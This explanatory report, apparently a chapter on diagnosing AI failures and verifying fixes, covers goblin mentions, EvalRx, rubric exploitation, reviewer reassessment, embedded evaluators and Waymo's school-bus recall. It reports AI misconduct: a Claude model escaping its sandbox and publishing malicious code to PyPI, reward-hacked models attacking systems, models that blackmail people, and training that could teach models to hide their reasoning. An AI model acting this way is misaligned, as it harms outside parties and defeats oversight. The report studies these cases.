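Switching the whole fix off and on, as an earlier section described, shows that the fix works but not why. To test the diagnosis, the developer must restore the suspected cause and nothing else. Here the developer could paste the text of the separate files below the user's message, with no line between them, and see whether failures rise to the level of the other group. The developer can also test separately the two ways the fix might work, by adding only a row of dashes to mark the boundary or only a warning at the top of the prompt to advise caution.

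With ordinary software, such a test can give a very clear result. Anthropic isolated a short piece of code that triggered the 2025 fault in its method for finding the most likely text fragments when run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is good evidence that the error came from how the TPU software carried out the operation.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

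OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses several kinds of evidence to diagnose a harmless fault. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and later models used goblins and other creatures in even more of their metaphors.

OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If the habit had instead come from a general internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

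This concentration left the cause unclear, because the setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the mentions by itself. OpenAI therefore examined the reward it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond that setting.

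In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This removed the setting where the habit was most visible but left its source in training. GPT-5.5, which never had the setting, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with goblins. Someone who looked only at the fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions could have concluded that the Nerdy setting was the cause and that the problem was solved.

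OpenAI then gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction against mentioning goblins, which addresses the symptom. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with creature words, which is aimed at the cause. If the diagnosis is right, a model trained this way should stop talking about goblins even without the instruction, but OpenAI's article doesn't report whether one did.

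### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

A model's own account of its reasons is a tempting basis for a diagnosis, and Anthropic relied on one when it investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are separate from the one at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

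Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so on 30 July 2026 Anthropic attributed the attacks to this mistaken belief. If that explanation was right, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model stop.

To test whether Mythos 5's belief about its target explained its conduct, Anthropic edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added signs of a real network just before the point where the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor explanation for its conduct.

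Belief still played some part. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the code by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Another test suggested that what Anthropic calls momentum also contributed. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since.

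Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. This description fits the conduct better but doesn't explain where it came from. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Even so, newer models reason in this biased way less often. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 in Anthropic's test, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic hadn't aimed for this result, because it hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the investigation. But it found that more alignment training lowered the score, which may explain part of the improvement.

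Anthropic also tested a suspected cause by deliberately introducing it. The company suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in its training tasks, makes models more willing to break out of sandboxes. In a simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight models without this training never did. So reward hacking can lead to this behavior, but Mythos 5 was one of the eight, and the experiment doesn't show that reward hacking caused its attack through PyPI.

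### EvalRx: testing the diagnosis separately from the repair

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, turned the distinction between a diagnosis and a repair into a procedure. EvalRx is a system in which AI agents look for patterns in a model's failures, propose explanations, test them and try repairs. It works in this order:

1. Before any analysis, the software divides the test cases into an exploration set and a confirmation set.
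2. On the exploration set, the agents measure many features of each case, such as whether the model's answer changes when they reword the question, and check which features go with failure.
3. They write down one to three hypotheses. Each names a mechanism, the cases it affects, the expected direction and minimum size of the effect, and the statistical test.
4. They freeze the hypotheses, meaning that nobody may change them any more, and run the tests. Each hypothesis ends up as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
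5. They try repairs on the exploration set, starting with the least invasive kind, and freeze the best one. The old and the repaired model then attempt the same cases from the confirmation set.

EvalRx accepts a repair as the next version only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The frozen test supported the diagnosis.
- The gain on the affected behaviour exceeds a minimum set in advance.
- Any loss elsewhere stays within a limit set in advance.
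- The repair is of a permitted kind. Changes to prompts and surrounding software come first, and retraining the model always needs human approval.

Under the third condition, the developer compares the repaired model with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the limit is a loss of 2 points on other tasks, and each of four successive repairs lowers the score by 1.5 points. Every repair passes when compared with the previous version, but the fourth version is 6 points worse than the original. The second repair would have failed a comparison with the original. Liu and colleagues accepted at most one repair for each model and task, so their experiments don't show how well a longer series of repairs works.

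They describe three cases in detail: ChartQA, which contains questions about charts; the word-sorting task, which asks for lists in alphabetical order; and MMAU, which tests understanding of sound.

| Task and model | Before | After | Fixed | Broken | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, Gemma-4-E2B | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | Supported |
| Word sorting, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | Supported |
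| MMAU, Gemma-4-E2B | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | None supported |

On ChartQA, the agents began with 26 measurements and screened nine, one of which was still significant after correction for the number of tests. The resulting hypotheses, about calculation errors and inconsistency across datasets, passed their frozen tests. The repair has the model transcribe the chart and then zoom in on details.

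On MMAU, tests of two hypotheses were inconclusive, and tests of a third, that the model was relying on what its knowledge of language made likely, refuted it. The agents still tried a repair inspired by the two inconclusive hypotheses. The repair had the model verify its answer before committing to it, and raised the score by 17 points.

The MMAU gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the repair did nothing, a split as uneven as 30 fixed and 8 broken would occur about 0.05% of the time. The gain is also larger than the one on word sorting, where the tests supported the diagnosis. The size and statistical significance of a gain therefore don't show whether the diagnosis was right. Liu and colleagues call the MMAU result an empirical repair whose mechanism is unresolved. EvalRx should not accept it as a new version under their four conditions, because it fails the first.

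Even on ChartQA, the repair may have worked for a reason other than improving calculation. Writing out the values in a chart could help a model that misreads them as much as one that calculates badly. Checking whether the model's original errors on the 45 fixed questions were mostly calculation errors would help to settle this.

More generally, Liu and colleagues say that their experiments may favour repairs tailored to the diagnosed examples, because the agents tested their hypotheses and chose their repairs on the exploration set. EvalRx can test hypotheses on a third set of cases, but in pilot runs, a separate set contained too few failures of each kind to support many of them.

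This problem affects the diagnoses but not the gains in the table, which come from unseen cases. If a pattern suggested a hypothesis, it will still be there when somebody tests the hypothesis on the same data, even if the pattern arose by chance and the hypothesis was frozen before the test. The signal on ChartQA had a p-value of about one in a million, so searching through 26 measurements can't explain it. But the signal shows only that some feature is correlated with failure, and the proposed mechanism should still be tested on new cases.

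It is also unknown whether diagnosis leads to better repairs. Liu and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with agents that use the same budget to search for repairs directly.

### Supplying the missing instruction

People often explain a language model's failure by saying that nobody told it what to do. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by supplying the instruction. The paper studied rubrics, lists of criteria and points that a grader uses to score answers. Developers increasingly let language models write rubrics and then use the scores as rewards in training.

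Qin and colleagues gave models questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence contained no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An attacking model then wrote an answer to suit the rubric and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. The researchers count a rubric as exploited when an answer that violates the evidence scores at least as high as the honest one.

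The original prompt for writing rubrics did not mention honesty, so the missing instruction was a plausible cause. The researchers added a general instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence and repeated the test on 45 especially difficult questions:

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Exploited without the instruction | Exploited with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 16 (36%) | 10 (22%) | 0.109 |
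| GPT-5.6-sol | 19 (42%) | 16 (36%) | 0.508 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 (67%) | 22 (49%) | 0.039 |

Adding the instruction didn't fix the fault in Sonnet 5, although a developer who looked only at that model might report that the missing instruction had been the cause. Nearly half of Sonnet 5's rubrics still failed, and its improvement isn't significant after a correction for three comparisons. The failures were avoidable, since rubrics that followed a correct statement of what the evidence permits were never exploited on the same questions. Qin and colleagues conclude that missing instructions do not account for the vulnerability.

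That conclusion holds for the one wording they tried, with one rubric drawn per question. A clearer instruction might have worked better. A failed fix, like a successful one, can mislead about the cause. If the fault remains, the suspected cause may be wrong, or the change may not have removed that cause. A model instructed to be faithful may be unable to apply the instruction when it writes a rubric.

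The exact percentages also depend on the model that checks for violations. In a related test of 45 rubrics by Opus 5, one checker flagged 15 as exploited, while two others each flagged those 15 and more, for totals of 30 and 34. A stricter checker would therefore probably have found more remaining failures.

### Criticism of root cause analysis

In the industrial routine of corrective action, organisations are supposed to find the root cause, but safety researchers have long objected that there often isn't one. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have so many defences that an accident requires several faults at once, each harmless alone. He thinks singling out one fault satisfies a social need to assign blame and does not reflect how the system failed.

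*Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this view to software and quotes Cook and three other researchers, who say the contributing conditions are usually ones that people associate with success. For example, the email agent is useful because it reads attachments, opens company files and sends mail, and the leak requires all three abilities.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a cataract operation in which the surgical team implanted the wrong lens. Investigators found that an assistant had brought a second lens into the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital trained its staff, improved its records, put up a poster about double checks and wrote a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another patient received a wrong lens that the surgeon had chosen.

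Nobody knows how many errors the measures prevented, so one recurrence doesn't show that they were useless. But the protocol relied on surgeons not making the same mistake as the assistant. Peerally and colleagues say that investigators under time pressure may stop at a cause that suits everyone, and tend to choose weak remedies such as reminders. *It's time to step it up* cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most solutions were training, changing a process or reinforcing a policy.

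Methods for finding root causes have little evidence behind them. In *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, Card (2016) makes this point about a popular technique in which investigators keep asking why until they reach a root cause. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls the pull towards a single cause "root cause seduction". In mental health care, investigators rarely find root causes, according to *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*.

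AI developers are also tempted to stop at the first cause they find. Anthropic found three changes behind the Claude Code complaints, and an investigator who had stopped at the first would have correctly diagnosed only part of the problem.

A fix can be useful without a complete explanation of the failure. If a failure requires three conditions, removing one is enough, and it makes sense to choose the one that is easiest to remove. Cook objects that an identical accident was unlikely to happen again anyway, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing, and that each new safeguard makes the system more complex and creates new ways to fail. This objection is convincing for rare disasters, but less so for an agent that fails in 30 of 100 similar mailboxes. In that case the same combination clearly recurs, and a developer can measure whether removing one condition helps.

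Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis promising and want hospitals to keep using it, but with better-trained investigators, analysis of many incidents together and routine monitoring of whether the remedies work. AI developers can analyse failures in bulk more easily than hospitals can, since an evaluation may produce hundreds in a day.

### When an unexplained fix is good enough

An unexplained fix is acceptable if the failure is mild and easy to notice, the developer can test the fix in nearly all the situations where the system will be used, and the fix is easy to reverse. Codex's instruction not to mention goblins meets these conditions, and users will notice if it stops working.

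A fix can also be good enough because it works whatever the cause. After a change to the software that selects Claude's next words triggered the fault on one model, Anthropic reversed the change in September 2025. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Claude Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too, as a precaution. They also replaced the fast, approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient, so they no longer needed to know exactly when the approximate method failed. Similarly, an email agent that has no access to the payroll folder cannot leak the payroll file, however easily it obeys planted instructions.

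Repeating the test is not enough for rare and serious failures. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which is far too high for an agent that can attack outside systems. A developer who understands the cause knows which situations are dangerous and can concentrate the tests on them. Without that understanding, the developer has to rely on limits that hold even if the agent misbehaves, such as cutting off its internet access.

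Using a fix on another system also requires either knowing why it worked or testing it again. The MMAU repair helped one small model, but nobody knows why, so there is little reason to expect it to help another. Training methods need particular care because they can improve test results without improving behavior outside the test, as in Anthropic's attempts to train away blackmail.

A fix needs testing even when the diagnosis is correct. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected a real error, but removing the old workaround exposed a second bug. Developers should therefore record whether they know why a fix works and under which conditions they tested it. If they don't know why it works, a new model or a change to the surrounding software is a reason to test it again, and they shouldn't remove it just because the fault hasn't appeared for a while.

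## Asking reviewers to judge again

A re-run counts passes and failures by a fixed rule, but some questions about a fix need a person's judgement. In a reviewer reassessment, people judge again, after the fix, whether the original concern still stands. The reviewers may be the staff who found the fault, specialists such as doctors, or an outside organisation. They can correct a misleading score, but their verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the system.

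### What reviewers add to a re-run

Reviewers can tell whether the fix addressed the concern behind the test. The email company worried that salary data would reach outsiders, but its grader may count a failure only when the agent sends the payroll file. If the repaired agent instead quotes three salaries in a reply to the attacker, the grader will record a pass, but anyone who reads the reply will see that the agent still leaked salary data.

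Reviewers can also compare the evidence with the claim. If a developer writes that the agent "now ignores planted instructions" but tested only instructions in attachments, a reviewer can narrow the claim or ask for more tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misconduct, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A suitable claim about the email fix would be that the agent obeys fewer than 5% of planted instructions, wherever they appear.

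Finally, reviewers may notice a new problem that no test measures. For example, the repaired agent might attach a security warning to every invoice, and its users would soon stop reading the warnings.

METR (2026) twice reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The first review covered the report as METR initially received it, and the second took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR explains that the evidence for the second review included five passages that the public could not read, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because METR kept both versions, each with an appendix on how they differ, readers can see what the first verdict was and what changed it. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

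### How a second verdict goes wrong

A reviewer who knows that colleagues spent a month on a fix expects to see an improvement, and may decide doubtful cases in the fix's favour. A reviewer who suspects that managers just want to close the issue may decide them against it.

Reviewers' memories of earlier cases cause a different problem. A reviewer who rejected an answer in March may reject it again in April to stay consistent, without reading it properly. If reviewers recognise a repaired case, they may look only for the old fault and overlook a new one.

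Reviewers' standards also change over time, which is called rater drift. To someone who has just read 200 bad answers, a mediocre one looks good. Sometimes the organisation rewrites its criteria between the two reviews, or a more lenient reviewer replaces the original one. Changing an automatic grader has the same effect on the score, but a developer can store the old grading program and run it again, whereas there is no way to restore a human reviewer's earlier standards.

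The remedy is to have today's reviewers rate the old outputs again. Suppose reviewers found 30% of an old system's outputs acceptable, and after the fix they find 50% of the new system's outputs acceptable. The developer had mixed the old outputs in with the new ones, without labels:

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 30% | 42% |
| New outputs | – | 50% |

The old outputs have not changed, so the rise from 30% to 42% comes from the reviewers. The fix accounts for 8 of the 20 points.

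Even the 8 points may be due to chance. With 200 outputs of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, and with 800 of each, from about 3 to 13. A paired comparison would usually narrow the interval.

The old outputs have to be a random sample of everything the reviewers saw the first time. If the developer resubmits only the rejected ones, some will pass by chance, just as failed tasks do on a re-run.

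Re-rating also assumes that reviewers became equally lenient towards both versions. This assumption fails if somebody rewrote the criteria to describe the fix. A new rule that a good answer "states that it treats attachments as information" would favour the new email agent even if it obeyed as many planted orders as the old one.

### A sound procedure

1. Write down the criteria, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs, before anyone sees what the new version produces.
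2. Take a random sample of old outputs and get new outputs for the same tasks.
3. Remove version names, dates and other labels, and shuffle everything together.
4. Have at least two reviewers rate each output separately. At least one should have had no part in the fix or the first review.
5. Save both verdicts before the reviewers talk to each other. If a third person settles the disagreements, keep the original verdicts too.
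6. Only then reveal which outputs came from which version.

Hiding which version produced an output is called blinding. It can fail even with all labels removed, because the new version may write shorter paragraphs or often repeat a particular phrase. The developer can ask reviewers to guess the version of each output, but has to allow for quality also being a clue. In the example above, a reviewer who guessed "new" for every acceptable output and "old" for every unacceptable one would be right 54% of the time. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, something other than quality is revealing the version.

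A reviewer can't judge blind whether the original concern still stands, because they have to know what the concern was and what the developer did about it. Reviewers should make this judgement after the blind ratings, so that this knowledge can't influence those ratings.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers will agree on some outputs by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

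kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here are two reviewers' verdicts on 100 outputs:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 30% of the outputs (0.5 × 0.6) and both reject 20% (0.5 × 0.4), so they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

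High raw agreement can occur by chance when nearly all outputs are good. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 84. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Each reviewer rejects 10 outputs, but they both reject only 2 of the same ones. A successful fix can lower kappa by making bad outputs rare, even if the reviewers judge as well as before. The developer should therefore report raw agreement and acceptance rates along with kappa.

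Kappa does not detect drift that reviewers share. If Ana and Ben both become more lenient in the same way, they will keep agreeing while the score rises. This drift can be detected only by re-rating the old outputs.

Random disagreement makes a fix look smaller than it is. Suppose every output is really either good or bad, and each reviewer independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two reviewers then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), and the measured gain is:

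measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

1 − 2e = √(2 × agreement − 1)

With 70% agreement, the measured gain is about 63% of the true gain. The formula does not apply if the reviewers disagree about what a good answer is, because then there is no single true gain to measure.

### Model graders that agree with people

Many developers use a language model for the second rating because it is cheap, and report how often it agrees with people. Canesse and colleagues found 92.6% agreement for their grader of jailbreak repairs, but an overall figure like this does not show whether the grader applies the same standard to the old and new versions.

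In the following example, the grader agrees with people on 90 of 100 outputs for each version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, the grader rejects | 7 | 3 |
| People reject but the grader accepts | 3 | 7 |
| Grader accepts | 36 | 54 |

A grader's scores can show a gain of 18 points when people's ratings show a gain of 10, because the grader's mistakes favour the new version. This can happen if the developer used the same grader to choose the fix, or if the new version has picked up phrases that the grader scores highly. So people should rate a sample of outputs from both versions, and the developer should count the grader's mistakes in each direction separately for each version.

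### Clinicians and ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad responses in three kinds of conversation, and used them to teach the model and measure the result. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the models' responses, or advising on the approach.

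Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind:

| Kind of conversation | Responses in the clinicians' comparison | Drop in undesired responses, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
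| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated score is the share of responses that comply with the taxonomies. OpenAI's headline figure is a third measure, a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short. It matches the company's estimates for real conversations, where such responses fell from the August version by 65% for the first two kinds and about 80% for emotional reliance.

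The clinicians' results are good evidence that the October model responds better than GPT-4o, but poor evidence of how much the October update helped. The August version of GPT-5 came between the two, so part of the 39–52% may come from the earlier switch to GPT-5. To isolate the update's effect, the clinicians would have had to rate the August version alongside the October one, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

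The automated tests do compare the August model with the October one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August model launched, so the company ran them on it afterwards. This is the right way to introduce a new test. However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August model may have scored lower than it would have on equally hard cases chosen without regard to those failures. OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade its answers. The rise from 27% to 92% shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted to teach it, but outside clinicians are needed to judge whether that helps people in distress.

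By the automated scores, undesired responses in the first kind of conversation fell from 73% to 8%. That is a drop of 89%, compared with 39% by the clinicians' ratings. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure the drop from different old models. They also don't show that the automatic grader agrees with clinicians, because both would have to rate the same responses to establish that.

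OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. Some of them may also have helped shape the responses they were rating, since the company lets one person do several of the jobs. Either could have made the new model look better.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were undesired, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of undesired responses, so readers can't tell which range is closer. By the formula above, random disagreement at this level would shrink a true gain of 20 points to between 13 and 15. This is a reason to think that the real improvement over GPT-4o was larger than the clinicians measured, but OpenAI doesn't report blinding them, and a lack of blinding could have inflated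 the measured improvement.

The addendum also includes tests of other abilities, which help show whether the update created a new problem. Most safety scores rose, though the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. With so many questions, the rise in made-up answers is probably more than noise. It is small, and OpenAI doesn't say what caused it, but a reassessment limited to sensitive conversations would not have detected it.

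In later work on recognising risks that only become clear over a long conversation, OpenAI also checked whether its new "safety summaries" had side effects in everyday chats. Users had no meaningful preference between responses that drew on the summaries and responses that did not. This check is useful when a fix is meant to affect only rare conversations.

OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with these, because its taxonomies and tools will change. If it keeps the responses from 2025, future clinicians can rate a sample of them alongside new ones.

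### Who chooses the reviewer

A company that picks, pays and briefs its own reviewers can influence their verdict without telling them what to write. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Two arrangements from autumn 2026 put outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with its internal systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models).

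In both cases, the company chose the evaluator. OpenAI must also approve each person from Transluce and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR was also unpaid for its recent assessment at Anthropic but received free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

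Reviewers who refuse payment are under less pressure, but they still want to be invited back. Goodfire's position is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can improve a fix, but a different organisation should then check whether the fix worked.

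### What the reviewer can see

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only the final version is also inadequate for checking a fix, because a reviewer who has only the repaired model cannot compare it with the old one.

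The new arrangements give evaluators more:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes and flagged behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many earlier transcripts |
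| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

The details of METR's terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the details of Apollo's come from Mowshowitz and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

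Suppose OpenAI trained a model to stop attacking outside systems and said the training had worked. If OpenAI shared checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before and after the change, Apollo could run both on scenarios that OpenAI had never seen. The training data would show whether OpenAI had trained on near-copies of its own test, as Anthropic did in its early attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people. Transluce could read the models' raw reasoning to check whether the newer one more often suspected it was being tested, and judge whether OpenAI's own tests would have caught the fault.

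METR's planned work at OpenAI could help find the cause of a fault. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints from the run, set its own priorities and read the monitoring records, so it might find when a fault appeared.

Access to people is more restricted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not amount to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive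 conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

An engineer who doubts a fix may not be on the list of reviewers. Test results show how the repaired system behaved, but that engineer may know that the team tried six versions and reported only the best one.

### What the reviewer may publish

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The newer terms are better. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but it decides what falls within the categories it can redact. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable.

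Redactions can still prevent readers from checking a verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can learn from a statement like this how much they have to take on trust. An evaluator checking a fix should at least be able to publish the old and new failure rates, the number of runs and who chose the tasks.

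Transluce's agreement has a gap in that if OpenAI first tried a fix on a model that only its staff use, Transluce could examine the result but not publish it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the full report, so somebody outside the team that made the fix would know the result.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. This is reasonable for a fault that attackers could exploit. But if assessors then describe only the repaired system, readers won't learn how bad the fault was or whether anyone outside the company tested the repair. Assessors should save the old system's outputs before the company changes anything, test the repaired system themselves, and publish both sets of results.

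## Watching the fix in use and deciding when to close the case

After a fix passes its re-test and satisfies the reviewers, the developer should still watch the system in use before closing the case, because a few hundred test tasks can't include every situation that users create. A fault can also return later, for example if a supplier replaces the model or a programmer deletes a prompt line that no longer seems necessary.

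Sometimes the same mistake occurs in another part of the system. Developers try not to let training rewards depend on a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that hides its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two separate technical errors at Anthropic that made rewards depend on this reasoning. Anthropic noticed one, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6. The other went unnoticed for longer and affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

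Redwood, an AI safety group, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the first error, and thinks inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the second. Such an inspection has only a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing an error that affects 8% of samples, but a 99% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%. Webull reports that the problem also affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 3,000 random episodes without an error to show that the controls achieve this.

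### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides a well-documented recent case of an AI fix that did not end the problem. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo attributed this to an August software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

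Waymo's engineers found this cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. After validation it described as successful, it updated all 3,067 cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The release also contained other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a clear improvement would not have confirmed the diagnosis.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. The rollout only began that day, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars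 pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the issue, and that Waymo received its 20th citation on 1 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations in total by mid-January.

At least one of the later violations happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, describes an incident on 12 January in which the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

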